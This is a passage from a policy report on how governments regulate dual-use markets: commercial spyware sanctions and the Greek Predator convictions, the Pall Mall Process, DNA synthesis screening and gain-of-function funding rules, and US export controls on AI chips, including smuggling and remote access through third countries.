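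Other governments gave the sanctions little support. By September 2024, 17 countries had signed a joint statement, first issued in 2023, pledging to work together against the misuse of commercial spyware. Ireland was the only country in the table to sign. The EU had passed no EU-wide law to curb the development or sale of spyware, and campaigners criticised it for not following the American sanctions. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch politician who had worked on the European Parliament's inquiry, suggested sarcastically that Washington should sanction European governments too.

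### The convictions in Greece

In 2022 a Greek financial journalist, Thanasis Koukakis, and an opposition leader, Nikos Androulakis, learned that someone had targeted their phones with Predator. Investigators eventually identified at least 87 targets, including ministers and military officials. The head of the national intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their jobs.

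On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou, the Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company had allegedly bought Predator. Their offences included breaching the confidentiality of telephone communications and illegally accessing information systems. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said that no spyware company executive had previously received a prison sentence.

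Each defendant's terms for the various counts add up to 126 years and eight months, but Greek law caps the time to be served at eight years, according to *Lawyer Says Intellexa Founder Admitted in Israeli Court Filing to Selling Predator*, from the Greek news site Dnews. This explains why news reports give different figures. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* gives eight years each, while Amnesty International's *Greece* gives 126 years and eight months each. The Record's *Intellexa founder, three others sentenced to 8 years in prison* mentions both figures but could be read as giving the longer one for all four people together.

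None of the four has gone to prison. The court suspended the sentences until the appeal, which a three-member court in Athens is due to begin hearing on 11 December 2026, according to Dnews' *Υποκλοπές* ("Wiretaps"). Dilian says the verdict contradicts the evidence and makes him a scapegoat.

Greek courts could convict people whom American sanctions had only inconvenienced, because the spying took place in Greece against people living there. A European conviction would also affect the defendants abroad. Scott-Railton pointed out that many countries have extradition treaties with Greece and that banks avoid people with criminal sentences. The convictions could be overturned on appeal, however, and they concern surveillance in Greece, not the sale of spyware to governments elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that eight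 victims are also seeking €1 million each in civil court from Intellexa S.A. and people they link to it.

The courts have not established who operated Predator in Greece. The government denies buying or using it, and the judicial authorities cleared the intelligence service and political officials in July 2024. Yet Dilian says that Intellexa sells only to government agencies and never ran a system in Greece. Koukakis argues in a request to prosecutors that, if Dilian is right, the operator was either the Greek intelligence service or a foreign state (Dnews, *Greek Wiretapping Victim Seeks Reopening of Predator Investigation Following New Claims*).

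A lawyer for the victims says Dilian has acknowledged, in a lawsuit in Israel, that he lawfully sold Predator to the Greek authorities. No court has tested that claim. The prosecutor of Greece's Supreme Court has shelved a complaint from a serving intelligence officer who was himself a target and wanted an espionage inquiry, finding that it offered no new evidence. So far, Greece has been more willing to pursue the sellers than to identify their customer.

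### American money in the same market

While the United States was blacklisting spyware vendors, more American investors were funding them. Graham and colleagues report that the number of US-based investors in the dataset rose from 11 to 31 in 2024, making the United States the largest source of investors in it.

The rise is striking, but the figure has limits. The first edition counted 12 American investors, but the researchers later removed L3Harris because it did not fit their definition. Another passage in the first edition mentions 14 American entities that had invested in vendors or suppliers. More importantly, the dataset counts investors rather than the amount they invested. Twenty new names could represent many separate investments or a few deals with several backers each.

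American companies have invested in spyware vendors even while the US government restricts some of them. In late 2024 the American firm AE Industrial Partners invested in Paragon, an Israeli vendor whose spyware the Italian government used against human rights defenders. In early 2025 another American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the US Entity List since 2021. The list restricts exports to the companies on it but evidently did not bar Americans from investing in them.

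This differs from displacement because the money came from the country that had imposed the restriction. The United States could have closed this gap without anyone else's cooperation. The increase in investors therefore shows that American policy was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence of what a consistent policy could have achieved.

A consistent American policy might have a considerable effect, because the United States is a large potential customer as well as a source of capital. President Biden's executive order of March 2023 barred American agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant threat to national security, so a vendor that wants American contracts has a reason to be careful about its other customers. That incentive is much weaker for a company like Intellexa, which has found buyers in Sudan, Egypt and Vietnam.

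Blacklisting a company also does not remove its people from the market. Founders in the first edition of the dataset had been involved in an average of 2.2 companies, and an engineer who leaves a blacklisted vendor takes skills and contacts along. The Treasury's decision to sanction individuals as well as companies therefore makes sense.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get governments, companies and campaigners to agree on responsible conduct in the trade. In April 2025 it produced a non-binding Code of Practice for States, which 27 countries had signed by July 2026. The code sets out what governments should do about the development, facilitation, purchase and use of commercial hacking tools. It also covers resellers and brokers, although Roberts and colleagues think too little of it deals with what these intermediaries do.

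Some of the countries that matter most take part. Panagiotopoulos lists the United States, which influences the market; Italy, Luxembourg and Ireland, which host vendors or parts of their corporate structures; and Poland, Hungary and Greece, where serious abuses have occurred. But Israel and India were absent from the founding declaration in 2024, and the clusters around their vendors made up just over half of the dataset's first edition. Vendors that object to the norms can still move to major seller states that have not accepted them.

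Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, defends starting with a small group of like-minded states. She says earlier diplomatic initiatives on cyber issues gathered many countries and achieved little. She also says that drafting the code led governments to debate their use of these tools for the first time, which is modest progress on a subject they prefer to keep secret.

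Critics object that the process makes spyware respectable. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, calls it a framework that "encourages, recognizes, and anticipates further spyware use". The code does accept that governments will keep buying spyware. The Atlantic Council argues that a complete ban would be worse, because governments that lost spyware would push harder for built-in access to everyone's encrypted messages. This is plausible, but it assumes that governments with spyware will not demand such access anyway.

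In November 2026 the Pall Mall Process produced guidelines for companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 governments adopted them. The guidelines ask firms to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Firms that ignore them face no penalties. The United States backed the guidelines, but human rights groups said they fell short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

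Evidence that any of this has changed what governments buy or license is hard to find. A consultation for the guidelines drew 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies, and found that firms apply safeguards such as customer vetting unevenly. The growing number of countries that have bought hacking tools is not evidence either way, because the count is cumulative and cannot fall. Nineteen months is also a short time for a voluntary code to influence contracts that may run for years. Most of these governments could comply if they chose to, unlike many that struggle with Resolution 1540, so training would make little difference.

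The guidelines rely on governments to pressure companies through procurement and export licensing. In 2024, the Atlantic Council had proposed applying such pressure by having all 17 signatories of the joint statement require vendors to disclose their suppliers and investors before bidding for contracts. Many vendors claim to work only for governments, or only for Western ones, so losing these customers would hurt them. A government acting alone may fear that a vendor will refuse its business and sell to others, but a vendor could not easily refuse all 17.

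## DNA suppliers and pathogen research under uneven national rules

The Pall Mall guidelines rely partly on governments' power as customers, and the United States has a similar power in biology as a funder. It pays for much of American life-science research, so it can attach conditions to the money without passing a new law. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and in November it told funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen customers' orders. Neither rule binds a private company that takes no federal money, and foreign laboratories with their own funding can ignore both.

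### What DNA suppliers sell and check

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. Products range from short strands to whole genes, and most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms. Some laboratories can make DNA themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. Officials usually call the business "nucleic acid synthesis", a term that also covers RNA, a molecule closely related to DNA.

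The DNA synthesis trade is dual-use because a company that supplies vaccine researchers could also supply someone who wants a weapon. Screening gives buyers reason to worry about leaving a trace, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it decided against ordering anthrax. Synthetic DNA is still hard to turn into a working weapon, as Aum's failures with natural bacteria suggest.

Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The supplier may still fill the order, since many legitimate researchers study dangerous organisms. The US health department's guidance,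 outlined in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends verifying the final recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

This method works best for threats that resemble something already in the databases. Gammack warns that it becomes less reliable as AI tools help people design sequences unlike anything in nature, so a supplier that screened well a few years ago may not do so now.

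### Rules in four markets

The American row in the table follows NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The other rows follow *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a 2026 review by Mehta and Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University.

| Market | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
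| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if the law passes |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, although some large suppliers say they screen |

Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists had synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and the US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days to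 write it, but they finished about 15 months late.

Under the new policy, funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To be eligible, a supplier must check its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. NIST will run mock attacks on suppliers to see whether their screening works. The earlier system relied on self-declaration and had no such tests. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

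Nagin's findings on deterrence suggest that NIST's tests may matter more than the five-year penalty, because the tests raise the chance of catching a careless supplier. But NIST may not be able to afford them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New American rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding.

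The policy's larger weakness is its coverage. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. That figure understates the problem because it covers only research, and someone planning an attack may not belong to a research institution.

Congress could close the domestic gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, including foreign suppliers, according to an opinion article supporting the bill (Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). A House bill followed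 on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. NTI wants a combined law that also covers American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, since foreign buyers could otherwise get products from American companies that American buyers could not.

The British guidance tells suppliers how to check sequences and customers and when to escalate a doubtful order. But Britain has no equivalent to the American funding condition, so a British university can buy from any supplier.

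The EU proposal is the strongest of the four on paper. It covers privately funded buyers, and a supplier that breaks the rules could be fined up to 5% of its annual worldwide revenue. But national governments would carry out the audits and impose the penalties, so enforcement could vary from country to country, as it has for spyware exports.

In China, screening depends on the companies. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major suppliers, belong to the main industry consortium and attest that they follow its protocol. Mehta and Hopkins take this as a sign that American and Chinese companies can agree on security requirements even when their governments distrust each other. However, these attestations are self-reported, and Chinese suppliers outside the consortium have not made them.

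### What a supplier gains by not screening

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva, maps the world's DNA suppliers. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that IBBIS knows of more than 700 suppliers, of which only 69, less than 10%, have a screening system that an outsider can identify. The share of the world's synthetic DNA that is screened may be higher, because the map counts companies rather than orders, the largest suppliers commonly screen, and some of the others may screen without advertising it.

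Screening costs money, slows some orders, and occasionally means turning a customer away. A supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Economists call this a free-rider problem because the careful companies pay for protection that everyone enjoys. Gammack says that competitors who do not screen may win the order, and he expects that someone will eventually put the money ahead of voluntary guidance. He may be right about the incentive even though his company would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same cost.

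Under the November policy, only suppliers that want federally funded customers have a new incentive to screen. Such a supplier may decide to screen all its customers because running two systems is awkward, but NTI notes that nothing requires this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

Mehta and Hopkins expect American market power to do more. American buyers account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases, so foreign suppliers that want their business would have to meet American requirements, which could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. Their argument predates the November policy and fits a rule for the whole American market better than one for federal grantees. They also treat all orders as equally risky, but nearly all orders come from honest customers, and the rare dishonest buyer has every reason to choose a supplier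 that American rules do not reach.

Biosecurity experts often call DNA synthesis a chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. It is a weaker chokepoint than advanced chipmaking equipment because there are more than 700 suppliers, so a buyer refused by the best-known companies can still try hundreds of others.

How easily a buyer can find a lax supplier therefore matters a great deal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants a malicious buyer to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. The invented example with 20 countries suggests that this uncertainty may matter as much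 as the 80% target. But it is hard to preserve when honest buyers need a public list of certified suppliers.

### Shared standards and their uptake

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for its members that defines what counts as a match, when to escalate an order and which records to keep. Mehta and Hopkins explain that the consortium wanted to reduce "venue shopping", in which someone tries several suppliers to find one that will sell without screening. Venue shopping is jurisdiction shopping on a smaller scale, since two suppliers in the same city can have different standards.

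The protocol has not removed those differences. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, companies have compiled their own lists of dangerous sequences, so one may flag an order that another accepts. Consortium membership doesn't guarantee careful screening either. In one published test cited by Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, filled orders that effective screening should have stopped. This result is evidence against blaming the problem mainly on lax countries, and it is a good argument for independent tests like those NIST is supposed to run.

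In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated standard for screening DNA orders. Governments can copy its text into law, and large customers can demand compliance in their contracts. No country has to adopt it, and it is unclear how many suppliers follow it.

IBBIS tries to make screening cheaper and easier to start by offering suppliers a basic tool called the Common Mechanism. Specialists from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it. IBBIS is deliberately based in Switzerland so that suppliers will not see it as serving one country's policy. That could matter where officials regard export controls as an American project.

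Interviews that IBBIS conducted in 15 African countries partly support this approach. Researchers there reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, mainly because few African countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Zakaria and colleagues conclude that suppliers often fail to screen because nobody has asked them to or they cannot afford it, not because they object. One of the four authors works at IBBIS and another at SecureDNA, which provides screening software, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though it is believable.

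They also worry that rich countries will set the entry requirements too high. A small supplier with no biosecurity specialist may give up if the first standard it encounters requires protection against AI-designed sequences. They suggest that such a supplier start by comparing orders with a recognised list, confirming the customer's identity and address, and naming an employee to handle suspicious requests. More demanding checks could come later.

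Starting with basic screening risks letting a supplier with a token system claim to screen. A basic check is still useful if it leads the supplier to warn others about a suspicious buyer, but such warnings do not cross every border. Mehta and Hopkins say that mistrust between the United States and China can inhibit the sharing of information about suspicious customers, even though that information would help when someone places orders in both countries.

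Free screening software does not cover the cost of staff who investigate matches or the revenue lost when a supplier refuses an order. *Developing a Common Global Baseline* accepts that suppliers need further incentives, especially outside the United States. Many American suppliers agree and have asked for a law. In June 2026 their leaders joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Big companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so Congress has reason to listen to smaller suppliers too.

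A government that wants to require screening needs a definition of adequate screening, and the voluntary groups have been writing one for years. But after more than 15 years of voluntary protocols and guidance, fewer than a tenth of known suppliers visibly screen, so the standards seem unlikely to spread to the rest without some obligation.

### American limits on high-risk pathogen research

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists use it to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory or that someone could misuse the results.

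In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for new proposals.

President Trump's order of May 2025, which also called for new DNA rules, suspended federal funding for a broader category of dangerous research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued instructions on 7 May and 18 June 2025, the second on terminating or suspending projects (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out a permanent ban on federal funding for such work, at home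 or abroad. The suspension remains until agencies have set up the new reviews and issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

A project that might fall under the ban can receive money only after an independent board reviews it. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is dangerous, and the board may audit up to 25% of declarations that the work is not dangerous. A researcher who fails to notice and report dangerous results can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

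The policy is harder to avoid than the DNA rule. A university that takes federal life-science money must report dangerous research on its premises each year, even if a private donor pays for it. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although refusing may hurt its chances of getting a grant later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American institutions would require a new statute.

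### Did the restrictions move work abroad?

Some microbiologists have predicted that American limits would drive this research to other countries. The prediction makes sense for a virologist whose foreign collaborator already has a high-security laboratory, trained staff and a willing funder, but less sense for someone starting without these, because such laboratories are expensive and take years to build.

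There seems to be no documented case of a laboratory moving an experiment to another country because of the 2014 pause or the 2025 order. That is weak evidence that none moved, since a research group has little reason to announce such a decision. A foreign paper on a restricted topic would not prove displacement either, because the foreign team might have done the work anyway. Better evidence of displacement would be an American project that stopped and then resumed elsewhere with the same people, or a much larger rise in foreign work on the restricted viruses than in similar fields.

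In the spring of 2014, several months before the pause, NIH awarded a grant for coronavirus research to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The pause therefore cannot explain why the collaboration began, although commentators have sometimes cited the institute as an example of relocation. Whether NIH later applied the pause correctly to experiments under that grant is a separate dispute.

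The pause was also a poor test of displacement because it applied to American-funded research abroad. One of the two bird-flu experiments that set off the controversy in 2011 took place in Rotterdam with NIH funding. A researcher who moved there during the pause but still depended on NIH money would not have escaped the restriction. That required changing funders, whether or not the researcher also changed countries.

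It is too early to see much effect from the 2025 order, since research groups need years to raise money and set up a laboratory. The policy that followed also closes off the easiest route abroad, which would be to give an American grant to a foreign partner. It bars federal funding for any life-science research in listed countries of concern. In other countries, the funding agency must make sure that the foreign institution meets American safety standards.

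This might persuade some foreign laboratories to improve their safety to keep American funding. But a laboratory that loses its grant is no longer bound by the grant's conditions, so if another funder replaces the money, the same work could continue with less oversight. How often this happens will depend on how many foreign funders are interested.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) made a different objection in July 2026, saying that the policy defines the banned categories broadly and that ending this research would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases and outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the policy as a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards, but he would rather invest in safer facilities and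 training at home than prohibit research. If ASM is right, some of the work will not happen anywhere. Supporters of the ban would welcome that outcome for the most dangerous experiments, but it would be a loss if it included vaccine research.

American export law reaches further than the funding rules because it also applies to private companies. Sharing proprietary information on how to produce certain pathogens with a foreign colleague can require a licence, even if both people are in the same American office. Americans anywhere also need permission to provide any service they know may help someone develop biological weapons. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that these rules can delay safety tests of AI models, because many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. A licence can take a month or more, while AI companies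 try to finish their tests in weeks. The three propose a narrow exception for approved testers, which would be a sensible way to keep the control without obstructing safety testing.

### American and Australian oversight

Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 covers work with genetically modified organisms regardless of who funds it. The law exempts some low-risk work, but riskier experiments need a licence from a national regulator, and proceeding without one is an offence. A scientist in Australia who loses public funding therefore cannot avoid the licence by finding a private donor.

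US rules on select agents, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, legally bind every laboratory that holds them. But government review of experiments that could make other pathogens more dangerous still depends largely on federal funding. A private American company that works with an unlisted organism may not need federal approval for the experiment itself.

The American system is stricter in one respect, because it rules out federal money for a whole category of research. Australia's regulator decides case by case and could in principle license an experiment that the US government would refuse to fund. An American team that took such a project to Australia would still have to convince a regulator with the power to reject it. That would be much less worrying than a move to a country where nobody reviews the work, but a simple count of relocated projects would not distinguish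 between the two.

### Guidance for countries with few biosafety staff

In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, Patrick and Barton (2024) find no comprehensive global system for governing these risks, only overlapping treaties, organisations and industry groups. Resolution 1540 obliges states to control materials for biological weapons, but it was not written to guide laboratory safety or the review of research proposals.

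The World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for responsible life-science research in 2022. In it, WHO asks governments to manage biological risks throughout a research project and to coordinate the agencies involved, according to Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*. WHO designed the framework to be adapted to local conditions, so a country with few biosafety staff can fit it to the people and institutions it has. The framework is not binding and WHO cannot enforce it, so a government can endorse it without having anyone to read research proposals.

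Zhang goes further than WHO by suggesting an order in which governments could build such a system. In the first year, a country would give an authority legal responsibility, have research institutions review risky projects and improve its detection of outbreaks. Over the next two years, it would add laboratory risk management, worker protection and emergency plans. Expensive work such as cybersecurity audits would come later. This order is sensible for a ministry with a handful of specialists, although Zhang acknowledges that several of the later steps are based on Zhang's own synthesis rather than direct evidence.

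The full plan assumes that a country already has publicly funded research institutions and access to at least one high-containment laboratory. Countries without these would start with basic governance and disease surveillance. Zhang includes private laboratories within a country but leaves out research that a multinational company spreads across several jurisdictions, where it would have the most freedom to choose the rules it works under.

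## AI chips: resale through third countries and rented computing abroad

AI chips are a much stronger chokepoint than synthetic DNA because the chips that train and run the most capable models come from only a handful of companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the kind that prints the finest patterns.

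Compute is also easier to control than an AI model's data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, that suppliers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and that the number of calculations gives a rough measure of a model's capability. But export controls also depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop restricted companies from using it over the internet, and the controls do not themselves provide these abilities.

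### What the American rules restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The controls limit China's ability both to buy such chips and to make them. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the aim of those additions as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule brings them under American law.

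The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last days in office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries, which would also have covered the trained parameters of some AI models. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), restricting everyone first and then granting exemptions would give Washington leverage, because data-centre companies that wanted chips would have to track and report where they put them. This resembles the row in the invented 20-country example in which all 20 follow one common decision.

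Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally withdraws the Diffusion Rule and targets particular countries and practices. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is American and the seller reports the transaction. A separate provision covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

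The United States loosened its rules for China itself while tightening those for third countries. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chips. The following month BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a laboratory test in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity that American customers buy for domestic use.

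Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back most of the chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 without permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

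The newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested China might be able to buy them in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Until then, Chinese developers have three main ways to get access to them from abroad.

| Route | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Resale to China through a third country | Illegal without a licence, but the first sale to a country such as Malaysia usually needed none | The first sale also needs a licence in five countries, unless the recipient is American-owned |
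| Renting chips in a foreign data centre | BIS had advised that the service was outside its rules | Data centres need licensed chips if they serve Chinese companies above a set threshold |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Licence needed since October 2023 | Licence still needed, with closer checks on ownership |

### Illegal resale

A smuggler buys chips in a country where the sale is legal and sends them on to China without the required licence. The supplier sees a buyer that looks like an ordinary data-centre company.

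Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined public evidence with a probabilistic model in a report for the think tank CNAS (2025). They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. On their figures, smuggling supplied between 1% and 30% of the capacity for running AI models that China acquired that year. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a nuisance to a serious failure of the controls, and quoting only the median gives a false impression of precision.

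Epoch AI, a research group, estimates chip smuggling with Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain quantity a range, and a computer repeatedly draws a random number from each range and calculates the total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the ranges, which Epoch bases on indictments and investigative journalism. These sources cover only schemes that somebody noticed, which could make the total too low, though it could also be too high if reporters or prosecutors exaggerated a case.

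ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, the Nvidia chip of 2022, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. If all of the 140,000 smuggled chips that CNAS estimated were as powerful as an H100, they would make up 5% of that total. The comparison is loose because it sets one year of smuggling against a stock that China built up over several years.

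The US Justice Department has indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, whom it accuses of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China. At an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 60,000 to 80,000 chips, equal to about half of CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. If the charges are right, the scheme began inside an American company, and foreign customs officers could at best have caught what the company missed.

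By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling since Trump returned to office, according to a government statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The alleged schemes involved billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nobody knows how many smugglers there are, so these figures are little help in estimating a smuggler's chance of being caught, which matters more for deterrence.

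The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, suggests that enforcement is slow even when officials have a suspect. BIS began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company together. The United States added Megaspeed and six other companies in the region to its Entity List only on 23 November 2026 (Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*).

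Epoch cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported from Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the American statement announced no charges against it. It is hard to blame a lax foreign government for the 17 months between the inspection and the listing, since Singapore had helped with the inspection. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed came much sooner than the listing and probably had more effect, because a data-centre company has few alternatives to Nvidia.

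### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also leave the chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. For years BIS advised that its rules did not cover this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that a company renting out computing capacity does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user.

The gap may have been partly deliberate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that leaving cloud access open let Washington watch what Chinese technology companies were doing, protected the market share of American cloud services, and gave the United States something it could later take away. The first two benefits are most convincing when an American company runs the data centre. Washington can see much less when the operator is local and does not report its customers.

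Demand for chips then rose in countries near China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. It attributes this mainly to data centres serving China and partly to smuggling. This looks like demand displaced from China, although Malaysia's second finance minister says that mostly Western companies run the largest data centres there and use them chiefly for their own needs. Some of the growth would have happened without Chinese customers.

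The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. It expected smuggling to provide only 7% in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If these forecasts are roughly right, renting was on course to supply more than four times as much capacity as smuggling, so even stopping all smuggling would have left the larger source in place.

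Details of individual projects are harder to confirm. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* relays a New York Times report that A201, a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027, will hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. Its operator is expected to sell the computing power to a large Chinese technology company.

Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a November 2026 social media post that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips. The claim needs confirmation. Even if true, it would not show whether the companies rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones in China.

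### The new limit on rented computing

The November rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. TPP stands for total processing performance and measures the power of a chip:

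TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation.

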